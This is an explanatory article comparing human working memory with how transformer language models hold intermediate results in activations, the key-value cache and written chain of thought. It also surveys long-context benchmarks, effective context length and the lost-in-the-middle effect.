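# Context windows, scratchpads and chain of thought as working memory in language models

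## Working memory in people, and where a language model keeps information

Working memory holds a small amount of information for a short time while a person uses and changes it. Psychologists have studied it for half a century because reasoning, mental arithmetic and understanding speech all seem to draw on it. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no separate part that does this job, but two of their abilities might do it. A model can consult a long stretch of text, its context window, each time it adds a word, and it can write out intermediate steps before it answers.

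Some AI researchers call a model's written reasoning steps working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, uses the term for a store of intermediate results that a system can use in further reasoning. It argues that on hard enough tasks, today's models have to keep these results in their written reasoning. Whether the term fits depends on what working memory does in people and where a model can store a partial result.

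### What psychologists mean by the term

A person can multiply 38 by 27 mentally by working out 38 × 20 = 760, then 38 × 7 = 266, and adding the two to get 1,026. While working out the 266 (itself 210 plus 56), they have to remember the 760 and that they still need to add it. On paper the arithmetic is the same, but they can write the 760 down instead of remembering it. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) treats mental arithmetic as a natural case of working memory because it combines processing with the brief storage of partial results. Keeping just the original problem in view can also help. In *Working memory and children's mental addition* (Adams and Hitch, 1997), children between seven and eleven added pairs of multidigit numbers, and could add longer ones when both numbers stayed visible during the calculation.

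The standard account of working memory goes back to *Working Memory* (Baddeley and Hitch, 1974). The paper tested a common assumption among psychologists that the short-term store, which lets people repeat back a phone number, also serves as a workspace for thinking. There was little evidence for this, and one patient's case counted against it. He could repeat only two digits but showed no general impairment of learning or comprehension. Baddeley and Hitch imitated his condition in healthy students by filling up their short-term memory while they did another task. In the reasoning task, a student saw a sentence such as "A is not preceded by B", then the letters AB, and had to say whether the sentence was true.

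Holding one or two extra letters in memory made no reliable difference to reasoning time (3.31 seconds per problem against 3.20). Holding six letters did have an effect, which depended on the instructions. Students who knew that their times would count only if they recalled every letter slowed from 2.73 to 4.73 seconds. A group told to treat both tasks as equally important hardly slowed, but its recall dropped from 5.5 letters to 3.7. In another experiment, students recited six random digits aloud while they reasoned, and their times rose from 2.79 to 4.27 seconds. Repeating the word "the" raised their times only to 3.13 seconds, so most of the slowdown came from remembering the digits rather than from speaking. The slowdown was greater for harder sentences.

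Baddeley and Hitch concluded that people have a limited "work space" that storage and processing share, together with a speech-like store that can hold a few items with almost no effect on the rest. In later versions of their model, a central executive directs attention, a phonological loop maintains sounds by silent repetition, and a visuospatial sketchpad does something similar for images and places. In 2000 Baddeley added an episodic buffer, which binds material from different sources into single items. *Awareness as the heart of working memory* (Allen, Baddeley and Hitch, 2026) renames it the awareness buffer and puts it at the centre of the model. On this account, the patient had a damaged loop and an intact executive.

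George Miller's famous early estimate of working memory capacity was seven items, give or take two. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the limit of the central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults, and his earlier review of the evidence found an average of about four chunks. A chunk is anything a person already knows as a unit. For someone who knows the American agencies, the nine letters F-B-I-C-I-A-N-S-A make three chunks. The lower figure appears when people cannot rehearse under their breath. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people under this condition recalled about three chunks, regardless of the length of the list or the size of the chunks. Psychologists still disagree about what kind of limit this is. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two views, one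 that working memory has a small number of slots, and the other that it is a shared resource, so items are held less precisely as more are added.

The line between working memory and short-term memory is blurry. *What are the differences between long-term, short-term, and working memory?* (2008) lists three definitions of working memory in use: short-term memory applied to a task, a system of several components that holds and manipulates information, and the use of attention to manage short-term memory. In all three, working memory involves using information as well as holding it. Repeating a phone number needs only short-term storage, while repeating it backwards needs working memory. Long-term memory is the vast store of what a person has learned, and it can last a lifetime.

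A comparison with machines needs criteria that do not presuppose a brain. The psychological work supplies five:

1. Working memory holds things briefly. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives 15 to 20 seconds for short-term storage without rehearsal.
2. It has a small capacity, of around four items.
3. A person can manipulate the contents: reorder them, combine them, replace an old value with a new one.
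4. It loses things through interference, when other material gets in the way.
5. It supports multi-step thought, by carrying the result of one step to the next.

Psychologists have long argued over whether memories fade with time alone, even without interference. Hitch and colleagues, whose original model had traces in the loop decaying within about two seconds, now regard the question as open. The evidence that interference impairs memory is much stronger. In experiments that Hitch and colleagues review, people tried to remember coloured shapes and then saw one more shape that they could ignore. The extra shape hurt recall more when it came from the same set of colours and shapes, and some people reported one of its features by mistake.

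A store can have some of the five marks of working memory and lack others. Paper, for example, supports multi-step thought, and a person can cross things out on it, but a sheet holds far more than four items and does not go blank after twenty seconds. The same could be true of a store inside a language model.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically on the order of 100,000 entries. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and mixes in information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per token. This can be pictured as a grid, with the text running from left to right and the layers from bottom to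 top.

Inside a layer two things happen. The first is attention, which lets a token take in information from other tokens. Following the notation of Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the layer computes three new vectors from the vector at each position *i*: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all positions up to and including *i*, and forms a weighted sum of the values:

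$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}\right), \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. Loosely, the query represents the kind of information relevant to a position, a key represents the kind of information available at another position, and the value is the information taken from that other position. Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel. The second component is a small network that processes each position separately. The layer adds the results of both to the incoming vector and passes the sum to the next layer.

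At the top layer, the network uses only the vector above the last token to compute a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the program draws one token according to those scores. After "The capital of France is", it will probably draw "Paris". The program appends the new token to the text, and the process starts again, with that token entering the bottom layer like any other. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and each forward pass yields one new token.

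Two features of this design matter for memory. First, the number of layers, called the network's depth, is fixed. Easy and hard tokens go through the same number of layers, and complexity theory puts formal limits on what a single pass of this kind can compute. Second, the restriction $j \le i$ in the formula means that a token can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones, so the vectors above it stay the same as the text continues. Instead of recomputing them for every new token, the software saves each layer's keys and values in a key-value cache, and each new pass computes only the column of vectors above the newest token.

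### Three places for a partial result

Suppose a model is working on 38 × 27 and has reached the intermediate result 760. One place it can hold the 760 is in its activations, the vectors that the network computes during the current pass. When the pass ends, the program discards these vectors, except for the keys and values that go into the cache.

A language model also keeps information in its cache. It can use the number 760 at a later token without having written it, provided that some layer encoded the number in a vector at an earlier token. Unlike the work space of Baddeley and Hitch, the cache does not allow revision. The program can add entries but does not change old ones, so if the model later corrects the number to 770, the entries that encode 760 remain beside the new ones.

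The last place is the text itself, where the model can write the token "760". People can read it there, which they cannot do with a vector.

The network's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, correspond to long-term memory. They stay fixed while people use the model. The parallel has some basis in neuroscience. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) contrasts human long-term memory, which is stored in the strength of connections between neurons, with working memory, which neurons are believed to maintain through their activity. The parallel fails in at least one respect, because people transfer material from temporary to permanent memory and a standard language model does not do so during use. Hitch and colleagues describe how the phonological loop first holds a new word as a string of sounds, which becomes an entry in long-term memory after the person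 hears it repeatedly. A standard language model can pick up an invented word from the text in front of it, but it does not retain the word in a new conversation.

The three places also differ in what a later step can do with the 760. Inside the grid, information moves only up, from one layer to the next, and to the right, from earlier tokens to later ones. Moving right also means moving up, because each layer builds its keys and values from the output of the layer below. If the 760 first appears in the output of layer 20 in a 32-layer model, a later token can use it in layer 21 at the earliest, which leaves twelve layers to work with it. If the next result needs eight of those, four remain for any later steps. A chain of dependent steps inside the grid can't be longer than 32 layers, however long the text is.

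A written token gets around this. Once "760" is part of the text it enters at layer 1 like everything else, and the whole stack is available to build on it. If a model writes ten tokens and then answers, the computation behind the answer can run through up to 11 × 32 = 352 layers in sequence. In a standard transformer there is no other way back down, which is the core of the argument that Korbak and colleagues make: any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text somewhere. (Networks that loop their layers are a different matter.)

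### How much a written token carries

A token the model writes can carry far less information than the vector it is computed from. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Both figures are upper limits. No network is likely to make good use of every bit in its vectors, and a token in ordinary prose carries much less than 16.6 bits because the words before it make it partly predictable. The gap is large enough to remain after any reasonable correction.

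Some partial results lose more than others when they are written as tokens. A number such as 760 loses nothing, since a token or two can express it exactly. A half-formed judgement that weighs forty considerations against each other is harder to express in a single word. The program also returns only the token it drew, so a model that scored two continuations at 51% and 49% gets no direct record of how close they were.

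The cache makes the contrast less stark because it keeps the keys and values that the network computed from its rich internal vectors while producing each written token. In a 32-layer model that stores them at full width, they take up 2 × 32 × 65,536 bits per token, about half a megabyte (many current models store smaller versions). A written token can therefore work as a cue that steers the next pass towards the right entries in the cache, without having to contain a whole thought itself. The model may well be able to recover the near-tie between two continuations from those entries.

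The cache lets a model carry more information forward, but it doesn't raise the limit on how many dependent steps the model can take without writing. A later pass can read a cached result only at a layer above the one that produced it. An intermediate result from layer 20, for example, is available in full detail, but only to layers 21 and up. To use it at layer 1, the model has to write it out as tokens, which carry at most 17 bits each.

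A person multiplying 38 by 27 in their head can take as many steps as they have patience for, but has trouble keeping the numbers in mind. A language model has nearly the opposite problem, because it has plenty of room for the numbers but can take only a limited number of steps.

### Scratchpad, chain of thought, reasoning model

A scratchpad is a stretch of output in which a model writes intermediate results before its answer. The word refers to the space, which may contain no more than "760, 266". Chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, is intermediate reasoning written in tokens before the answer, typically in sentences such as "38 times 20 is 760, so what remains is 38 times 7." Many writers use "scratchpad" and "chain of thought" interchangeably, which does little harm when the scratchpad contains the reasoning.

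Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, when researchers found that models did better on many problems when prompted to think out loud. A reasoning model doesn't need such a prompt because it is trained to reason at length before it answers or acts. Korbak and colleagues point out that an ordinary model's prompted reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output, whereas the training of a reasoning model rewards the final answer. In the basic version of this training, nobody grades the reasoning steps, so they change only to the extent that they help or hurt the result. This makes a trained reasoning trace a better candidate for working memory than a prompted one, because the training selects for notes that are useful to the model.

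Theorists use the term "chain of thought" more loosely. Kolaitis and Sengupta define it as any sequence of intermediate tokens that a transformer outputs and takes back as input. The tokens don't have to make sense to a person, so a proof about chain of thought in this sense applies to gibberish as well as to plain English.

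## Nominal and effective context length

A model's nominal context length is the largest number of tokens that its developer says it accepts. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, this is a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Input and output share the context window, so a long reasoning trace takes up some of it. The model caches keys and values for any text that fits, but that doesn't guarantee that it can use the text well.

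The effective context length is the largest number of tokens at which a model still passes a stated score on a stated task. If $s_T(n)$ is the model's score on task $T$ with an input of $n$ tokens, and $\theta$ is the pass mark, then

$$L_{\text{eff}}(T, \theta) = \max\{\, n : s_T(n) \ge \theta \,\}$$

where $n$ runs over the lengths that somebody tested. Since the task and the pass mark are both part of the definition, a model has many effective lengths.

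### One model with three effective lengths

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, has a nominal length of 128,000 tokens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports its scores by length on several tasks, three of which are used as an example here. In QA1, the model answers a question from one document among many irrelevant ones, while QA2 questions draw on more than one document. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, with thousands of blank spaces inserted between the problem and the question. In this example, the model passes a task at a given length if it keeps 95% of its score on the shortest version.

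| Task | Score on shortest version | Pass mark | Longest version passed | Next length tested | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | 90.4% at 4K | 85.9% | 88.2% at 128K | none | 128K or more |
| QA2 | 71.2% at 4K | 67.6% | 68.4% at 32K | 67.0% at 64K | 32K |
| GSM8K with blanks | 87.8% with no blanks | 83.4% | the one with no blanks | 80.8% at 7,500 blanks | under 7,500 |

The longest of the three is at least seventeen times the shortest. The result also depends on the pass mark. With a fixed mark of 85.6%, GPT-4o would fail QA2 at every length, because it scores only 71.2% at 4K (about 4,000 tokens).

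These figures are also less precise than they look. If each score is based on 500 questions, a score near 68% has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between passing QA2 at 32K and failing it at 64K could easily be due to chance. Scores also don't always fall steadily as the context gets longer. With a pass mark of 88% on QA1, GPT-4o fails at 8K (87.2%) and passes at 128K, so the formula gives it an effective length of 128K.

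The filler text also affects how well a model finds information in a long context. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested Yi-34B, an open model with a claimed context length of 200K tokens, on finding a number in a long text. The model was almost perfect when the filler consisted of essays, but when it consisted entirely of similar sentences with other numbers, the score dropped by about 40 points at 256K, somewhat beyond the claimed length. The model often returned a number that appeared near the correct one in the text.

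### What the tests ask for

The best-known test is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one sentence into a long text, usually essays by Paul Graham, and asks the model about it at the end. In RULER's version, the sentence might be "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the question asks for the special magic number for long-context. The question repeats the words of the sentence, so a model can find the answer by matching words, without understanding the essays. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which introduces a test based on novels, adds that the inserted sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and calls such synthetic tasks a poor proxy for real ones.

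RULER, from the chip maker NVIDIA, extends this to 13 tasks. In some, the model has to find all of several needles, or one needle among lookalikes. In variable tracking, the text contains scattered assignments such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model has to list every variable with the value 12345. No single line shows that X3 belongs on the list, so the model has to follow the links. In aggregation tasks, the input is a long list of words and the model has to name the most frequent ones, which makes the whole text relevant. The last group, which includes QA1 and QA2, hides the paragraph that answers a question among other paragraphs from the same dataset.

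Hsieh and colleagues also wrote the opening words of each answer for the model, to stop it from refusing or writing explanations. RULER therefore mostly measures what a model can do with a long text without a scratchpad. In variable tracking, the model has to follow much of the chain inside its layers.

NoLiMa, a 2025 test by Modarressi and colleagues, keeps the single needle but removes the word overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the planted sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. In the attention formula, a query about Dresden has to match a key computed from the words "Semper Opera House".

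This change makes a large difference, at least for small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 86.4% on QA-1 at 4K and 77.0% at 32K, while its NoLiMa score dropped from 36.7% to 17.2%. The newer but smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa over the same range, but still scored 75.4% on QA-1 at 32K. The QA-1 scores alone would therefore be a very misleading measure of how well these models use 32,000 tokens.

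Other benchmarks resemble actual use more closely than RULER does. HELMET (2024) combines synthetic recall with tasks such as summarizing and writing answers with citations. LooGLE v2 contains questions about long real-world texts, including legal and financial documents and code, where the relevant passages lie far apart. It is harder to tell why a model fails these tests than why it fails RULER. A model may also know part of the answer from training, which would hide a failure to use the text. RULER's synthetic tasks largely avoid this second problem, but Hsieh and colleagues concede that they could not check whether those tasks predict performance on realistic ones.

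Developers' recent announcements include two further tests. MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) presents a long conversation in which the user repeats a request, such as for a poem about tapirs, and gets a different response each time. The model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the third. The eight-needle version has eight such responses, so the model has to distinguish similar items as well as find them. GraphWalks fills the window with a list of links between nodes in a network. In one variant, the model has to name a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. In the other, breadth-first search (BFS), the model has to find the nodes that can be reached from a starting node in a given number of steps, so the result of each step determines where to look next.

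### The RULER results of 2024

A long-context model passes RULER at a given length if its average score there is at least 85.6%. Llama2-7B, an older, small model from Meta, gets that score at its full context length of 4K tokens, or a few pages of text. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models at six lengths, doubling from 4K to 128K.

Nearly all of the 17 models found a single needle without trouble, but only Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed RULER at every length tested. Its score fell from 96.7% at 4K tokens to 94.4% at 128K, the longest length tested and about an eighth of its claimed million tokens. None of the other sixteen models had an effective length of more than half its claimed length. Four reached exactly half, including GPT-4, with 64K out of 128K. GLM4 and LWM both had a claimed length of a million tokens, but GLM4's effective length was 64K and LWM failed even at 4K.

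People often quote this result as a rule that models can use about half of their window, which is only a rough guide even for 2024. Because each test length is double the last, a model that falls just short at its claimed length gets an effective length of half or less. GPT-4's score crosses the pass mark somewhere between 64K and 128K. Effective length also depends heavily on the choice of pass mark. GPT-4's is 128K with a pass mark of 80%, 64K with RULER's, 32K with 90%, and 16K with 95%.

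A fixed threshold can also rank a model whose score drops sharply above one whose score drops less. LWM lost only 17 points between 4K and 128K, but it never passed because its starting score of 82.3% was already below the threshold. Mistral-v0.2 fell from 93.6% to 13.8% over the same range, yet its effective length was 16K.

Some models gave answers that hardly depended on the text in their windows. At 128K, over 80% of Yi-34B's answers to one of the word-frequency tasks were copies of the example at the start of the prompt. Mistral sometimes answered "the", "an" and "a", which are common words in English but were not in the list it had been given. In question answering, Yi's performance on long inputs approached its performance with no documents.

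### Frontier models in 2026

By 2026 several developers offered windows of a million tokens, and the best scores at that length had risen substantially. Almost all the available figures come from the developers. The aggregator site LLM Stats lists *MRCR v2 (8-needle)* results for eight models, all self-reported and none verified.

The highest developer-reported scores at this length come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model. On the eight-needle MRCR, Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512K to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Google uses its own test with a similar name, so its scores are not comparable with OpenAI's. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, that model averaged 84.9% at 128K tokens but 26.3% at a million. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports 91.8%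 and 54.0% for the later model.

Several of the figures for Anthropic's models are available only second-hand. The technology site All Things How reports MRCR scores from Anthropic's documentation for two versions of Claude Opus, and the developer site Agentpedia does the same for Claude Mythos 5's GraphWalks scores.

| Model | Test | Shorter input | Up to a million tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
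| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 100.0 (256K–512K) | 96.3 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.5 (256K–512K) | 73.8 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.9 (256K) | 78.3 | All Things How, from Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 59.2 (256K) | 32.2 | All Things How, from Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, BFS | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 | Agentpedia, from Anthropic |
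| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google's MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.8 (128K, average) | 54.0 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's MRCR v2, 8 needles | 84.9 (128K, average) | 26.3 | Google DeepMind |

Long-context performance has not improved steadily. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in software engineering, but its MRCR score at a million tokens was less than half of Opus 4.6's. Both models have the same nominal context length, so their specifications would not show the drop.

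A model's score at a given length also depends on the test. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on naming a node's parents but 79.4 on breadth-first search (BFS), which it had to do step by step. By RULER's pass mark, it would have an effective length of a million tokens on the first task and less than that on the second. CodingFleet, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74.0 on MRCR, 58.5 on parents and 45.4 on BFS at a million tokens. I would put little weight on a vendor's blog by itself, but both models scored higher on parents than on BFS.

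Anthropic has also changed which long-context benchmarks it reports. The long-context section of its February 2026 system card covers MRCR and GraphWalks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, that section contains only ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. ProgramBench is closer to how people use long contexts, but the change leaves no Opus 5 score to compare with Astra's.

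Written reasoning, as well as better use of the window, may account for part of the rise since 2024. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting, and higher effort usually means more written reasoning, whereas RULER kept written reasoning to a minimum. A model that writes as it works can note the position of each tapir poem, or the nodes it has reached so far in a graph.

### When a model can recite the evidence but not use it

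In many of these failures, the model seems not to have found the right passage. Du and colleagues tested how models perform when finding it is not a problem. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, and put irrelevant text between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the very start of the input, one of the easiest places for a model to retrieve it from. Besides GSM8K, they used multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and a simple exercise in which the model sees the values of 50 variables and must add three of them.

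Du and colleagues ran each problem twice. In one run the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and a single wrong token counted as failure. In the other it had to solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with a nominal context length of 128K tokens, could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly when the input was 30,000 tokens long, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in solving them dropped by 24.2%. Across models and tasks, they reported drops of between 13.9% and 85%.

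A model that can recite a passage exactly must have it stored in the cache and be able to reach it through attention. If the model still fails at a task that depends on the passage, the failure must come from how it uses the passage. Psychologists similarly distinguish short-term storage from working memory.

In one of their examples, the model was given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and had to find x3. Without filler, it answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it wrote out all the given facts and worked out that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

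Irrelevant essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Performance recovered somewhat, but with 30,000 spaces Llama still lost 48% on the addition exercise and Mistral-7B, the other open model, lost 30% on GSM8K. When the researchers put the evidence right next to the question, with the spaces before both, Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%, which distance between evidence and question can't explain.

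In the last version, the researchers masked the filler so that attention skipped it. The model attended to the same tokens as in the short problem, and only their position numbers differed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score fell from 97% to 47% on the addition exercise and from 86.1% to 66.5% on GSM8K. Mistral lost between 7.9 and 34 points, depending on the task.

I find the masking result striking but harder to interpret than the others. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and only 19.4 with visible spaces, even though masking should do less harm. Text with a gap of 30,000 positions is probably unlike anything in the model's training data, which may explain part of the loss. Du and colleagues link the effect to a bias in the positions models are trained on.

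A model that can recite evidence from its context may also fail to retrieve it while solving a problem. Each token the model recites helps it find the next, but solving a problem directly may require three values from different places at once, without that help. Du and colleagues measured recitation and problem solving in separate runs, so they showed that the model could retrieve the evidence when asked, but not that it did so while solving.

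Their remedy uses this difference by having the model first write out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt that contains only this evidence and the question. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so some of the benefit comes from the recitation itself. For GPT-4o on QA2, the gain was at most four points. In effect, the model copies the few things it needs from a large store into a small one before it starts solving the problem, and the small store resembles human working memory more closely.

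### Where length does less harm

The evidence that length alone hurts performance is strongest for the two small open models. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model with blank spaces, but did not check whether these models could recite the evidence, partly because they sometimes refused to. GPT-4o and Gemini solved the addition exercise perfectly at every length, and Gemini scored 6.2 points higher on GSM8K with 30,000 spaces than with none. The Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU, which left it at 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form, so I would not count it as evidence about reasoning.

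Other researchers still see finding the evidence as the main difficulty. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters and makes models cite the planted sentences behind their answers, which helps distinguish models that missed the evidence from those that misused it. The two positions are compatible because Du and colleagues made retrieval as easy as they could, while NoLiMa was designed to make it hard.

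Newer models seem less affected, though the evidence is patchy. Chroma, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew. Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores show that recall need not decline in this way. They don't settle the question Du and colleagues raised, because MRCR tests whether a model can reproduce a passage, which Llama could already do.

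Training can extend the usable length. Hsieh and colleagues found that versions of LWM trained on longer texts generally scored better on long inputs, although the version trained on million-token texts did worse at 256K than the one trained on 512K-token texts. Qwen2-72B, trained on only 32K-token texts, was among the best open models in their ranking, and larger models in the Yi family declined less than smaller ones as inputs grew longer. More recently, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported that Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR at a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

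Changing how a model represents position can also help. The method in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4K, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32K. By contrast, LLMLingua-2, which shortens the prompt by deleting tokens, lowered the model's scores at every length on both NoLiMa and QA-1. Shortening the input helps only if it keeps the information needed to answer the question.

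On some long tasks, results keep improving as the model uses more text. In ProgramBench, Claude Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one episode of up to a million tokens and 93% after five. Each episode began with an empty window, though, and only the code written so far carried over. Anthropic also let Opus 5 use up to ten million tokens on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, by condensing the context whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window. OpenAI goes further in its coding tool, Codex, where Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for details the notes left out.

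## Why material in the middle of a long text is used less well

How well a model uses a passage can depend on the passage's position as well as on how much text surrounds it. In 2023, several language models answered questions best when the relevant document came first or last in the input, and worst when it came in between. This became known as "lost in the middle". Human memory shows a similar pattern, since people who hear a list of words tend to recall the first and last ones best.

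### The experiments behind the claim

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built inputs in which they could move the relevant passage without changing the rest. They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model received this paragraph along with 9, 19 or 29 other Wikipedia passages, which a search system had picked as the most relevant ones that did not contain the answer. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens. An output counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

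The table shows accuracy with 20 documents, by the position of the document that contains the answer. For comparison, the researchers also asked the questions with no documents and with only the document that contains the answer.

| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
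| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 81.9% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, lost 22 points when the document containing the answer moved from first place to tenth, and regained about nine when that document moved to the end. The paper is known for this U-shaped curve, but the other models show it less clearly. LongChat-13B, an open model, mostly scored best when the document was at the start, and the scores of Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points.

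A larger window made almost no difference. The 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.7% with the relevant document in first place and 54.1% with it in tenth, nearly the same as the 4K version. GPT-4 did better overall on a sample of 500 questions, but it still did worse when the document was in the middle.

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored worse when the right document was in tenth place than when it had no documents, where it scored 56.1%. The gap was only 2.3 points, and each score has a standard error of about one point. It was wider with 30 documents, where the 16K version scored 50.5%, against 56.0% without documents. The prompt may account for part of this, because it included the instruction to answer "using only the provided search results". A model that missed the right document and followed this instruction would not give an answer it could have produced from training. The comparison is good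 evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo often missed documents in the middle, but weaker evidence that the extra text interfered with what it had learned.

The second task replaced ordinary language with a list of up to 300 pairs of long random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) dropped to 45.6% at its worst position. Putting the request before the list as well as after it raised the same model's score to 100%. A request that comes only at the end can't affect how the network encodes the pairs before it. In question answering, though, repeating the question at the start hardly changed how accuracy varied with position.

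Liu and colleagues also ruled out some simple explanations. The curve remained when they shuffled the irrelevant documents and told the model the order was random, when they replaced those documents with random ones, and when they used a version of MPT-30B without instruction training. The curve did depend on model size. The 7B version of Meta's Llama 2 did better only with material at the end of the input, whereas the 13B and 70B versions did better with material at both ends.

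### How the architecture favours the two ends

The causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, gives early tokens an advantage that grows with depth. Suppose a text has four tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over everything it can attend to. After one layer, the fourth position holds a quarter of each token. In the second layer, the fourth position again takes equal parts from all four positions, but these now contain mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of position 1, half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. Its share at the fourth position is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or about 52%.

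| What the fourth position holds | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of its input | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this for networks that consist only of attention. Attention doesn't have to be even. If $P_t(i \leftarrow j)$ is the share of input token *j* in position *i* after *t* layers, then for every token except the first

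$$P_t(i \leftarrow j) \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

with constants $C$ and $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so in the limit only the first token is left. The proof relies on the softmax, which never gives any token a weight of exactly zero. Every position therefore keeps taking in some of the first token, directly and through the tokens in between.

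Real transformers don't collapse like this, partly because they have residual connections, which add each layer's output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. The last row of the table imitates this by letting each position keep half of what it held. Token 4 now has the largest share and token 1 the second largest, with a dip between them. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) analyses the same kind of model for long texts and finds a rise towards the start and a spike at the final token. It also reports the U-shape in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 networks, and finds that standard training doesn't remove the dip.

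This curve measures how strongly each token influences the output, not accuracy, because an untrained network can't answer questions. The spike also covers only one token, which is too narrow to explain Liu's results. In those experiments, the last document was up to 100 tokens long, and the question came after it.

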